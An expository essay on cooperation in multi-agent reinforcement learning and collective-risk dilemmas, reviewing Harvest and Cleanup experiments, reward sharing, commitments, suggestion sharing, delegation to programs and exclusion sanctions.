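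Sustainability is about 500 if agents pick apples evenly over 1,000 steps, and about 100 if they pick them all in the first 200. Peacefulness shows how many agents are out of play. If twelve agents score 120 hits in 1,000 steps and nobody is hit twice during the same absence, the group loses 3,000 of its 12,000 agent-steps, or 25 per hit, which leaves an average of nine agents in play.

### From abundance to collapse and back

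A single agent on a small map learned to pick apples at a sustainable pace. Groups on a large open map went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

For about the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful because the agents were bad at picking them. The agents first moved at random, then gradually learned to head for the densest patches. They got no benefit from the beam and soon stopped using it.

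The agents then became better at picking apples. Each harvested as fast as it could, and the map was bare by the middle of an episode. At the worst point, every agent was worse off, and they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

The recovery began after about 1,500 episodes. Once apples were scarce, an agent could get more of them by removing a rival, so the agents started using the beam again and learned to use it even when apples were less scarce. Peacefulness kept falling, while efficiency and sustainability rose and ended slightly above their starting levels.

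The apples recovered because fewer agents were picking them at once. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often emptied the map before an episode ended. The agents had no reward for leaving apples or for sparing one another. A researcher who looked only at efficiency and sustainability could easily mistake the mature groups for cooperative ones.

Perolat and colleagues compared policies with and without firing using a Schelling diagram, which treats a whole policy as one choice between two options. The diagram plots the average payoff of each option against the number of players who choose one of them. Late in training, agents with a policy of firing earned more than those without one, whatever the others did, so self-interested agents would all end up firing. But the group's average reward was highest when seven players did not fire.

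After 500 episodes, each additional player who refrained from firing lowered everyone else's rewards, presumably because more agents were left to pick. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five players refrained, each additional one raised the rewards of players who still fired and lowered those of the others who refrained.

### Guarding a territory

An agent can also protect apples by keeping others out of one area. Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents use the beam. That agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, drove intruders out and collected more apples. It generally kept its own patch healthy, while the other eleven stripped most of the rest of the map.

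An agent with its own territory can conserve the resource even if it ignores everyone else's interests. If picking one apple now means three fewer later, a sole owner bears the whole loss instead of a twelfth of it, so it leaves the apple on the tree.

In another experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, and walls divided the map into regions. Rewards were much less equal when each region had a single entrance. The first agent to learn how to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. Its lead eventually faded when the regions were equally rich, but when one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up. With extra entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn had no lasting advantage.

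Perolat and colleagues note that fishers and people in laboratory games have divided up resources in a similar way. They suggest that trial-and-error learning may sometimes be enough to manage a common resource without negotiation. Their results support this if management means preserving the apples. But the agents preserved them by removing users or shutting them out, and a group that must keep all its members, such as the riders of a Megabike, would need another solution.

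### Cleaning a river for no reward

Harvest requires agents to hold back, while Cleanup, another widely used world, requires someone to clean a river. Apples grow in a nearby orchard only if the river is fairly clean. An agent earns 1 for each apple it picks and nothing for cleaning, and it can't pick apples while it is at the river.

Guo and colleagues include Cleanup in their SocialJax suite, with seven agents. The river stays clean for 50 steps. After that, each step brings a 50 percent chance that another tile becomes polluted, which adds up to about 475 tiles in a 1,000-step episode. If f is the polluted share of the river, the chance that an apple grows is

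α × (θd − f) ÷ (θd − θr),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of α. At or below the pollution level θr, apples grow at the full rate α, and at or above θd they don't grow at all. Guo and colleagues call θd the lower of the two thresholds, but that must be a slip, because apples would then grow best in a filthy river. If θr is 0 and θd is 0.4 (invented values), a river that is 30 percent polluted lets apples grow at a quarter of the full rate.

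In the Cleanup experiments, apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned. An invented example shows why this makes it hard for selfish agents to start:

| Other agents who clean | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff for cleaning** | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| **Payoff for only picking** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

These rows would form a Schelling diagram if plotted as two lines. When two agents are already cleaning, a third gains by joining them. When three or more are cleaning, another agent does better by staying in the orchard. But if nobody is cleaning, the first agent to start gains nothing, and neither does the second. Selfish learners therefore have little chance of discovering that cleaning can increase their reward. In SocialJax, agents that received only their own rewards scored 0.

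### Fear in Harvest, greed in Cleanup

Guo and colleagues drew their Schelling diagrams by mixing defectors and cooperators in every proportion and averaging the results over 30 episodes. The defectors came from groups where each agent received only its own reward, and the cooperators came from groups where all agents received a common reward.

In Cleanup, the motive to defect was greed, because a defector gained once enough others were cleaning. In the Harvest worlds, it was fear, because an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, but by defecting if some of them defected. On an open map, a single defector was enough to do severe harm, since it typically took the last apple in a patch. Cooperators lost even more because they held back further when a defector was around. In a version with two closed rooms, severe harm required more than one defector, because a lone defector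 that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

Cooperation in Harvest seems harder to sustain than the diagrams suggest. In them, Harvest resembles the Stag Hunt, where an agent does best by cooperating if it can trust the others to cooperate. But the defectors had learned among other selfish agents, where taking the last apple makes sense. An agent trained among cooperators might learn to take somewhat more than its share while leaving enough for the patch to recover. It could do better than the cooperators, and a diagram with only two kinds of policy wouldn't show this.

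SocialJax runs at least 50 times faster than the open training programs for Melting Pot 2.0, which makes it practical to try several learning methods on the same worlds. Its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier Harvest results because its apples regrow two to ten times more slowly than in the original. The chance of regrowth is 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two and 0.001 with one.

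### Mixing others' rewards into one's own

The simplest remedy is to reward every agent for the group's total. Each agent's reward then reflects all the harm it does to the group by picking too much and all the benefit it brings by cleaning. This raised the group's score from 67 to 420 on Harvest's open map and from 0 to 970 in Cleanup.

Another method, social value orientation, gives each agent a target for how its reward should compare with everyone else's. Guo and colleagues express the comparison as an angle:

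θ = arctan(average reward of the others ÷ own reward)

If an agent earns as much as the others do on average, the angle is 45 degrees. If it earns something and they earn nothing, the angle is 0, and in the opposite case it is 90 degrees. During training, the agent receives its own reward minus a penalty, w × |target − θ|, where w sets how much the target matters. A target of 0 makes an agent individualistic and a target of 90 degrees makes it altruistic. The groups scored as follows:

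| Target angle | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harvest, open map** | 79.7 | 69.0 | 68.3 | 238.4 | 254.5 |
| **Cleanup** | 0.02 | 0.06 | 50.6 | 1,060 | 1,411 |

In Harvest, agents with a target of 45 degrees had slightly lower returns than individualistic agents, although Guo and colleagues write that individualistic agents had the lowest. A likely reason is that a target of 45 degrees requires only equality, so all seven agents meet it perfectly if they strip the map equally fast.

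On the open map, altruistic agents scored 254.5, compared with 420 for agents with a common reward. They left about 38 apples, compared with about 24 under the common reward and fewer than one under individual rewards. The altruists were all leaving apples for each other. Guo and colleagues note that in extreme cases, agents may pick nothing at all. The number of apples left is therefore a poor measure of success by itself, because it can be high either when agents harvest carefully or when they don't harvest.

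In Cleanup, the altruistic agents outscored the agents that shared a common reward. Concern for others helps more when labor is scarce than when food is useful only if someone takes it.

All these methods assume that a designer can rewrite every agent's goal and measure every agent's reward. That is reasonable for a company training its own fleet of robots, but not for agents with different owners who each want their own agent to win. Even a single designer has to choose the target angle, and 45 degrees, though it sounds moderate, would have been useless in Harvest.

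### Giving away part of the reward

Agents can instead keep their own goals and hand over some of what they earn. In the method that Guo and colleagues call reward exchange, each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. Agent i ends up with

uᵢ = s × rᵢ + (1 − s) ÷ (n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards).

Two Megabike riders in the Prisoner's Dilemma show how this can remove the gain from defecting. Suppose each keeps 70 percent of its payoff and gives the other 30 percent. If both make the same choice, the transfers cancel out, and each still gets 3 for pedalling or 1 for resting. A rider who rests while the other pedals keeps 2.8 of its 4 units, and the other receives 1.2:

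| | Other rider pedals | Other rider rests |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedal** | 3, 3 | 1.2, 2.8 |
| **Rest** | 2.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

Pedalling now gives a rider a higher payoff whether the other rider pedals (3 against 2.8) or rests (1.2 against 1). In the original game, switching from pedalling to resting always raises a rider's payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3. After the transfer, if each rider keeps a share s of its payoff, the switch changes the rider's payoff by s × 1 − (1 − s) × 3, or 4s − 3, which is negative if s is below 0.75. Pedalling is therefore better only if each rider gives away more than a quarter of its payoff.

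A similar calculation fits the SocialJax results for Coins, a world for two agents. An agent gains 1 from any coin it picks up, but if the coin is its partner's colour, the partner loses 2. When each agent keeps a share s of its rewards and passes the rest to its partner, taking the partner's coin is worth s − 2(1 − s), or 3s − 2, which is zero when s is 2/3. With no exchange, the agents scored 39. When they kept 4/5 of their rewards, taking the partner's coin still gained them 0.4, and the score was 93. When they kept 2/3, the score rose to 162, and giving away more raised it only to 164. Fetching a coin also takes time, which may be why the agents stopped taking their partner's coins once doing so gained them nothing.

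Groups of seven had to give away more. The last column has all agents sharing equally, which is the same as a common reward:

| Share each agent keeps | 100% | 40% | 25% | 18% | 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harvest, open map** | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| **Harvest, closed rooms** | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| **Cleanup** | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

On Harvest's open map, agents that gave away 60 percent of their rewards did barely better than agents that gave away nothing. Moderate sharing worked much better in closed rooms, perhaps because walls already limit the damage one agent can do.

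In Cleanup, agents did worse when they shared everything than when they kept a quarter. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded mostly for other agents' apples can't easily tell which of its own actions helped, and that it can also learn to do nothing and rely on the others. The advantage of keeping a quarter over keeping 18 percent is uncertain because scores varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 340 and 410), but the gap between 1,780 and 970 is harder to attribute to chance.

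Reward exchange works only if every agent takes part. Suppose seven agents each earn a reward of 100, keep 25 and send 12.5 to each of the others. Each ends up with 100 again. If one agent stops giving but still receives, it ends up with 175 and the others with 87.5 each. Sharing reward is therefore a social dilemma too, because each agent gets more by keeping its own reward while the others share. Agents in SocialJax can't opt out, because the experimenters set the same share for all of them.

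The reward must also be something one agent can hand to another, as energy or money might be but a passenger's comfort is not. Somebody also has to know what each agent earned, to check that everyone has handed over the right share.

### Contracts and commitments

A contract can make payment depend on behaviour. Suppose two riders agree that anyone who rests while the other pedals must pay the other 1.5 units. The rester then ends up with 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by pedalling, and the pedaller gets 1.5, more than the 1 it would get by resting. Both riders therefore have a reason to pedal, and if both do, neither pays. This requires smaller transfers than sharing all rewards, but somebody has to observe who pedalled and collect the fine.

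Learning agents may still fail to find a suitable contract. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested MOCA, an existing method in which agents learn to agree on payments. MOCA's agents ended up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers attribute this to the test lacking the hand-written rules and well-chosen range of possible contracts that MOCA needs.

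Their own method binds actions instead of moving rewards. Each step of the game has three stages:

1. Every agent proposes its own next action.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If all commit, they must carry out their proposals. If even one refuses, everyone chooses freely.

A one-sided promise would not help here, because if one rider commits to pedaling, the other can rest and collect 4 units. Under the three-stage procedure, a rider who refuses to commit also releases its partner from the commitment. Each rider then gets 3 units if both commit and 1 if either refuses, so two selfish riders both have a reason to commit.

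In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the agents' probability of proposing cooperation and committing to it approached 1 as they learned, while their probability of cooperating without an agreement approached 0. They remained as selfish as before. When a partner proposed to defect, they refused to commit to cooperating, so the partner couldn't exploit them.

Two agents that always propose to rest can also get stuck, because neither gains by changing its proposal alone. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no agreement. Calculating this penalty requires an estimate of what every agent expects to earn, so this version can't completely hide the other agents' interests.

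In a small grid game that shows the method over several steps, two agents start at opposite ends of a row of cells. At each step, an agent earns 1 for every cell it has moved towards the other's end, and loses 2 for every cell the other has moved towards its own. If both advance three cells, each gets 3 − 6 = −3 per step, whereas each gets 0 if both stay where they started. Only the agents with commitments learned to stay.

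Sometimes no agreement about a single step benefits both agents. In another test, an agent that yielded lost 1 while its partner gained 2, and otherwise both got nothing, so neither would agree to yield once. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several steps at a time, the agents learned to take turns yielding, and each gained a net 1 every two steps.

The method also worked in public goods games with up to ten players, where the agents accepted more than 99 percent of the joint proposals. But all of these games are much simpler than Harvest, where a binding commitment to a single move, such as stepping left, has little bearing on whether a patch survives. The agents would need to commit to plans long enough for the apples to grow back, and the number of possible joint plans rises steeply with the length of the plan and the number of agents. Requiring unanimity could also be a problem,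 because one refusal would release everybody from the agreement, and on an open map even one defector can do severe harm.

Commitments require something that forces agents to keep their promises, but they don't require a designer to make the agents care about one another. In the experiments, the simulator enforces the commitments, much as a central server could enforce rules aboard a Megabike. Outside a simulation, the agents' owners would have to agree on who enforces them.

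### Suggesting what others should do

The remaining method keeps rewards private. In *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (Jin, Wei and Montana, 2025), each agent suggests actions to the others. One of the paper's examples is a shared electricity grid, where each household benefits if others use less power at peak times but may not want to reveal its routines or finances.

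Each agent learns a policy for itself and a suggested policy for each of its neighbours. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agents act, and each records its own rewards.
2. Each agent sends its neighbours the probabilities with which it chooses its own actions, and the probabilities it suggests for theirs.
3. Each agent adjusts its policy and its suggestions to increase its own expected reward, subject to two penalties. One is for behaving differently from what its neighbours suggest, and the other is for suggesting behaviour far from what they actually do.

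The penalties apply only where an update would otherwise widen the gap between the agent's action probabilities and the suggested ones, measured as the sum of their squared differences. Suppose an agent in Cleanup can either clean or pick. It cleans with probability 0.1, and the suggested probability is 0.8. The gap is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. If the agent cleans half the time, the gap falls to 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The agent gives up some apples to reduce the penalty, and how many depends on a weight that the experimenters choose.

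The suggestions convey information about rewards indirectly. An agent that benefits from a clean river will suggest that others clean it, even if it has never seen them do so. If everyone always followed this advice, nobody would pick apples, so the suggestions have to vary with the state of the river and the orchard.

Jin and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well the group does after an update, and they derive their training objective from it. The guarantee looks weak in practice because the limit includes a subtracted term proportional to the number of possible joint actions, which is 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, for seven agents with eight actions each. The researchers leave this term out of the training objective because the new policies don't affect it, but it still lowers the limit. Their program also uses approximations and may share suggestions only among neighbours.

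They tested the method in Cleanup, Harvest and other worlds, and report that it was competitive with methods that share policies or estimates of future reward, or that add specially designed rewards. To save training time, they used smaller maps and episodes of 100 steps. Short episodes may make Harvest easier, because agents that strip a patch spend less time without it.

Suggestion sharing hides each agent's rewards but reveals its behaviour, because each agent tells its neighbours how likely it is to take every action in every situation it has met. For a household, that could reveal quite a lot about when people are at home. The method also relies on penalties that a designer builds into every agent, even though each agent keeps its own reward. If the agents had different owners, one owner could remove the penalties from its agent and let it pick apples while the others cleaned the river.

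## When does the risk of a shared disaster make agents contribute?

In Harvest, leaving one more apple unpicked usually helps the patch a little. Some contributions, however, help only if together they reach a certain total. If villagers build a flood wall half as high as the water, their houses still flood and their labour is wasted.

A collective-risk dilemma turns this situation into a game with five parts:

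- a group of N players;
- an endowment b, the money each player starts with;
- a contribution, which each player may pay into a common fund;
- a target that the fund has to reach;
- a risk r, the probability that the players lose all their remaining money if the fund falls short.

Players never get their contributions back, and any contributions beyond the fund's target are wasted. If the fund reaches the target, the players who contributed least end up with the most.

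### Forty euros each and a target of 120

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, introduced the game and ran it with 30 groups of six people. Each player had 40 euros and could pay 0, 2 or 4 euros in each of ten rounds. The target was 120 euros, so a fair share was 20 euros per player, or 2 euros per round. Ten groups played at each of three risk levels:

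| Risk of losing everything | Left after paying a fair share | Average left if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 20 euros | 4 euros | 5 of 10 |
| **50%** | 20 euros | 20 euros | 1 of 10 |
| **10%** | 20 euros | 36 euros | 0 of 10 |

People clearly responded to the risk, but a group's failure to reach the target means different things at different risk levels. At a 10 percent risk, a group that cares only about average earnings should let the fund fail, because its members keep 36 euros on average by paying nothing and 20 by reaching the target. Such a group faces no social dilemma. At 50 percent the averages are equal, but paying is safe and not paying is a gamble between 40 euros and nothing. People who dislike gambles should prefer to pay, yet only one group in ten reached the target.

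The real dilemma is at 90 percent, where every player does better if all pay than if nobody does. The five groups that failed there narrowly missed the target, which is worse than paying nothing. If six players pay 19 euros each, the fund holds 114 euros, and each player has a 90 percent chance of losing the remaining 21 euros. That leaves each player with 2.10 euros on average, compared with 4 euros for players who never paid anything.

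Suppose instead that a group is 4 euros short of its target in the last round, and only one player, who has 20 euros left, might make up the difference. Paying leaves the player with 16 euros for certain. Refusing leaves an average of 2 euros if the risk of disaster is 90 percent, 10 euros if it is 50 percent and 18 euros if it is 10 percent, so the player should pay in the first two cases. The decision is easy because the player knows that this payment determines whether the group reaches its target. A player in the first round doesn't know whether 4 euros will be needed.

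Talking can reduce this uncertainty. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which groups did better when players could share their mood and expectations, although committed free riders didn't change their behaviour.

### The chance of being the decisive contributor

*Risk of collective failure provides an escape* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) uses a model to show how much this uncertainty matters. Each player contributes either a fixed fraction c of their endowment or nothing, and the group needs at least M contributors. If fewer contribute, there is a probability r that everyone loses whatever they have left.

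One player's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly M − 1 of the others contribute. If fewer do, the group misses the target anyway, and if more do, it reaches the target anyway. Let Γ be the probability that exactly M − 1 others contribute. By contributing, a player saves r × Γ × b on average and pays c × b. Dividing both by b gives the condition for contributing:

r × Γ > c.

The risk, multiplied by the probability of being the decisive contributor, has to exceed the cost as a share of the endowment.

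Santos and Pacheco use the example of a six-player group that needs three contributors, each paying a tenth of the endowment. A player is then decisive if exactly two of the other five contribute. There are ten ways to pick those two, so if each of the others contributes with probability x,

Γ = 10 × x² × (1 − x)³.

With an endowment of 40, a contribution costs 4. Its average net gain depends on how many others contribute:

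| Probability that each other player contributes | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of being decisive** | 7% | 20% | 35% | 23% | 5% |
| **Net gain at 90% risk** | −1.4 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 4.3 | −2.2 |
| **Net gain at 50% risk** | −2.5 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | −3.0 |
| **Net gain at 10% risk** | −3.7 | −3.2 | −2.6 | −3.1 | −3.8 |

Even at 90 percent risk, an agent loses money by contributing when hardly anyone else or nearly everyone else does, because one more contribution is unlikely to change whether the group succeeds or fails.

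### A failing equilibrium and a succeeding one

Santos and Pacheco then imagine a large population whose members play in random groups and tend to copy whoever earns more. If x is the share of contributors, and f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of contributors and free riders, the share changes at the rate

x × (1 − x) × (f_C − f_D).

The share of contributors grows when they earn more than free riders and shrinks when they earn less. At 50 percent risk, contributors earn more only while they make up between about 20 and 63 percent of the population. A starting share of 15 percent therefore falls to zero, while a starting share of 30 percent grows to about 63 percent as others copy the contributors. Above that level, an extra contributor makes the difference too rarely to gain from contributing, so the share falls back to about 63 percent.

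The population can therefore settle with either no contributors or a majority of contributors, and the tipping point between these outcomes is 20 percent contributors. At 90 percent risk, the tipping point falls to about 13 percent, and the successful population has more contributors, about 72 percent. If the risk is below about 29 percent, an agent never gains by contributing, because the chance that its contribution is decisive is never more than 35 percent, so the population always ends up with no contributors.

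Even in the successful state, some agents free ride and some groups fail. If 72 percent of the population contributes, a random group of six contains at least three contributors about 94 percent of the time. If 63 percent contributes, this happens about 86 percent of the time.

Large groups are harder to motivate, because each member's contribution is less likely to be decisive. If half the members have to contribute a tenth of their endowment, the risk must exceed 29 percent in a group of six before anyone gains by contributing. The threshold rises to 42 percent in a group of 12 and 86 percent in a group of 48.

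Santos and Pacheco use similar results to suggest that agreements within small groups might do more for the climate than world summits. That seems to apply the model too broadly. In the model, a group that reaches its own target is safe whatever other groups do, but a region that cuts its emissions can still be harmed by emissions from other regions.

They also write that rational players who met only once would all refuse to contribute, because free riders always earn more than the contributors in the same group. But each player chooses between what they would get by contributing and what they would get by refusing, not between their own payoff and a neighbour's. When a player's contribution is decisive, refusing makes the whole group fail.

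The model also overstates the cost of contributing to a group that fails, because it subtracts the contribution even when the disaster would have taken that money anyway. At 90 percent risk, contributing 4 to a group that fails reduces a player's expected payoff by only 0.4. Correcting this would lower the tipping point somewhat.

A population that has stopped contributing can start again. Santos and Pacheco also simulated 50 players who sometimes copied the wrong person or switched at random. When the risk was high, these accidents moved the population past the tipping point, and it spent most of its time with contributors in the majority, no matter how many it had started with.

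### When some members have less to lose

Members of real groups rarely face the same risk. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (Merhej, Melo and colleagues, 2022) tested how such differences affect learning agents. A population of 200 agents played in random groups of six, and each agent contributed either a tenth of its endowment or nothing. If fewer than three members of a group contributed, each member faced its own risk of a disaster that took 70 percent of its remaining wealth. This risk was high (r + δ) for half the agents and low (r − δ) for the other half.

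The agents used a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept one weight for contributing and one for refusing, and chose each action with probability proportional to its weight. After every game, it adjusted the weight of the action it had taken according to the payoff, and older games gradually had less influence. Each agent saw only its own actions and payoffs.

In the first experiment, δ was 0.1 and the average risk varied. Agents contributed more as the risk rose, and from an average risk of 0.3 upwards, the difference in risk between the two halves hardly mattered. At an average of 0.1, this difference reduced the number of successful groups and opened a large gap between the halves. The low-risk agents then had a risk of 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so they had nothing to gain from reaching the target.

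The second experiment varied δ while keeping the average risk at 0.5. As the risks moved apart, low-risk agents reduced their contributions by more than high-risk agents increased theirs, and fewer groups reached the target. The drop was steepest at a δ of 0.5, where half the agents were certain to suffer the disaster if their group failed and the other half were safe.

At that extreme, the endangered agents can't make up the difference. Only about 66 percent of random groups of six contain at least three of them, so about a third of groups miss the target even when the endangered agents always contribute and the safe agents never do.

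At every risk level tested, a single agent would have earned more by always refusing to contribute while the others kept their learned policies, so the agents contributed more than self-interest alone would justify. Merhej and colleagues suspect this happens because many agents change their behaviour at once. An agent that starts refusing saves its contribution, but if others start refusing at the same time, more groups fail, and the agent can't tell which effect it caused. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately.

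The remedy depends on whether the agents' risks really differ. If agents only believe they do, better information might help. If some agents really are safer, information could make things worse by confirming that they have little reason to contribute. For that case, Merhej and colleagues suggest contracts under which the endangered agents could pay the safer ones to contribute.

### Letting a program play

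Having people decide in advance might also keep them contributing. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 90 percent version of Milinski and colleagues' game, but let some people hand their decisions to a program. The programs followed simple rules and weren't language models.

Some participants chose from five programs. Three of these paid 0, 2 or 4 in every round. A fourth paid only if the others' contributions in the previous round totalled 10 or less, and a fifth only if they totalled 10 or more. Participants saw neutral letters instead of names such as "reciprocal". Others set up their own program by choosing a first contribution, a threshold, and a response for when the others paid more, less or exactly that amount. Nobody could change a program during the game. In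 a further condition, three people played alongside three programs taken from successful groups:

| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Six people** | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| **Six programs that people chose** | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| **Six programs that people set up** | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| **Three people and three programs** | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues attribute the higher success to commitment. People who play for themselves can start with good intentions, then see someone else contribute nothing and stop contributing out of anger or fear of being exploited. People who delegate have to think about the whole game at the start and can't act on such feelings later.

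The explanation is plausible, but the samples are too small to establish that delegation helped. Fisher's exact test on 8 of 12 against 13 of 15 gives a p-value of about 0.36, so the difference could easily be chance. The groups of six people also came from an earlier experiment. Payoffs varied more among participants who used programs, which is a disadvantage of delegation.

Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. People in mixed groups also tended to underrate the programs. In failed groups, 80 percent thought the humans had contributed more, although the programs had contributed very slightly more.

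A larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), found a less favourable result in 115 groups of four. Each player had 40 coins, the group needed 80, and the risk was 50 percent. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups that used programs succeeded (59 percent), compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves (84 percent).

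The programs contributed more often than people did, so selfishness doesn't explain their failures. When players could pay only 0, 2 or 4 coins, groups with programs paid an average of about 92 coins in the first game, well above the target. But their totals varied widely. If one group collects 60 coins and another collects 100, the average is on target, yet the first group fails and the second wastes 20 coins. People who played for themselves could see how much was missing and adjust their payments. They did best when they could also pay 1 or 3 coins, and 91 percent of those groups succeeded.

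After the first game, the groups learned that they would play again and could change their programs. Those whose programs had failed contributed considerably more the second time, whereas groups that had failed while playing for themselves tended to contribute less than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues take this as a sign that delegation may sustain cooperation in the long run. However, the comparison relies on only seven failed groups of people playing for themselves, and two games are too few to show long-run effects.

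The high success rate without delegation also shows that factors other than risk matter. Only one of Milinski and colleagues' ten groups had succeeded at the same 50 percent risk and with the same fair share of half the endowment. The later groups were smaller, their instructions didn't mention the climate, and some had a finer choice of payments. Any of these differences may have mattered.

### Paying to find out the risk

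So far, the players have known the risk. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a population of 60 agents in which the risk for each game is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. As in Santos and Pacheco's example, groups of six need three contributors, each paying a tenth of the endowment. Some agents always contribute and some never do. Others, called adaptive agents, pay a fee to learn the current risk and contribute only if it is at or above their threshold.

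A rough calculation shows what knowing the risk is worth. Suppose the endowment is 1, a contribution is 0.1, and an agent has a 20 percent chance of being decisive, whatever the risk. Contributing is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.5. An agent that always contributes gains nothing on average, because 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0. An agent that contributes only when the risk is above 0.5 does so in half of the games, when the average risk is 0.75. It gains 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.05 in those games, or 0.025 over all games. Knowing the risk is worth a quarter of one contribution, so an agent that must give up more than that to learn it is better off not looking.

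In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, adaptive agents were most likely to take over the population when the fee was low and their threshold was about 0.5, though another threshold produced more cooperation. With a threshold of 0.2, adaptive agents contributed in most games, and more groups reached the target than in a population without them. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, fewer groups reached it than in a population without them. Agents who know the risk can choose not to contribute when it's low, which may benefit them but leaves the rest of their group short of contributors.

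Making the information more expensive increased cooperation when the threshold was high, because it drove out agents that mostly refused to contribute, but reduced cooperation when the threshold was low. So cheap and accurate warnings help a group only if its members are willing to act on moderate risks.

In the model, the adaptive agents always learn the exact risk, which gives them an unrealistic advantage. Real warnings can be wrong, and Zhou and colleagues leave that case for later work.

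### A vehicle with a threat behind it

The decisive-contributor condition suggests how riders might respond to the threat on a Megabike, although nobody has tested this inference there. Suppose eight riders escape only if at least four pedal, and otherwise the threat is certain to catch them. If survival is worth 100 units and pedalling uses 1, as before, a rider should pedal when its chance of being decisive is above 1 percent.

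If each of the other seven riders pedals with probability 0.5, the chance that one rider's effort decides the escape is 27 percent, and that rider has a strong reason to pedal. The chance falls to about 0.3 percent if each of the others pedals with probability 0.9, and to about 0.4 percent if each pedals with probability 0.05. In both cases the rider does better by resting. The threat motivates a rider only if that rider's effort may decide the escape, however much the rider wants to survive.

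Making escape harder can make riders either more or less willing to pedal. If all eight have to pedal, and each is sure that the other seven will, each has a strong reason to pedal because the group can't escape if anyone rests. But if each of the other seven pedals independently with probability 0.5, all seven pedal only once in 128 times, and the eighth rider's effort is probably wasted. As in the Stag Hunt, the riders then need to trust one another.

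A leader could help by saying how many riders the escape requires and naming them. If the bike needs four and the leader names exactly four, each of them knows that the bike won't escape without their effort, provided the rest stay idle. But if even one of the four is exhausted, the bike might not escape.

The Megabike also differs from Milinski and colleagues' game in how long the danger lasts. Their players contribute to a fund over ten rounds and face the possible loss once, at the end. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* describes the usual version of the game, in which the risk disappears if the total exceeds the target. On the Megabike, the threat remains in the next round, and earlier pedalling helps only through the distance it has gained.

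A success rate that is acceptable for a single danger may be far too low for a repeated one. In Santos and Pacheco's model at 90 percent risk, in the equilibrium where most groups succeed, a random group falls short about 6 percent of the time and so suffers the disaster about 5 percent of the time. A vehicle that faced this 5 percent risk every round would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten rounds and a 36 percent chance of surviving twenty.

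When a danger returns, riders can learn from a narrow escape and pedal harder next time. But each escape uses energy, and if the group shares its loot equally, the riders who pedal every time are likely to drop out first.

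## Does excluding free riders help a group survive?

Riders who always pedal would last longer if their group stopped sharing loot with those who don't. But a group that needs every member weakens itself by cutting one off, and the penalty may not matter much to the free rider. Someone who avoids every fight has little use for a sword, so withholding swords is unlikely to change their mind.

Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues (2023) simulated this problem in *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions (Full)*, using scripted agents that fight their way out of a pit. An excluded agent gets no loot but stays in the pit and can still fight, unlike a rider expelled from a Megabike. The group got further with short exclusions than with none, but long exclusions of fixed length could be about as bad as no exclusion.

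### Fighting, defending and cowering

Each level of the pit has an enemy that the group must kill before moving on. In every round of a battle, each agent chooses one of three actions:

- **Fight:** the agent adds its attack value to the group's total and loses the same amount of stamina.
- **Defend:** the agent absorbs damage equal to its defence value.
- **Cower:** the agent sits out the round and regains 1 percent of its starting health and stamina.

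The enemy dies if the total attack exceeds its resilience, X. Otherwise it deals up to Y damage. The program subtracts the defenders' defence values from this damage and divides the rest equally among the agents who fought or defended. If everyone cowers, all living agents share the full damage. An agent dies when the damage it receives exceeds its remaining health.

The enemy's strength depends on the number of players N, their starting health H and stamina S, the number of levels L and the current level c:

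- X = δ × (N × S ÷ L) × σ
- Y = δ × (N × (H + S) ÷ L) × σ
- σ = c ÷ L + 0.5

The program draws δ at random between 0.8 and 1.2, separately for X and Y. The experiments used 90 agents and 60 levels, with starting health of 1,000 and stamina of 2,000. On level 30, σ is 1, so if δ is also 1, X is 3,000 and Y is 4,500. On level 60, both are 50% higher. Blackledge and colleagues also multiplied X and Y by an unspecified factor so that groups wouldn't win easily whatever the sanction.

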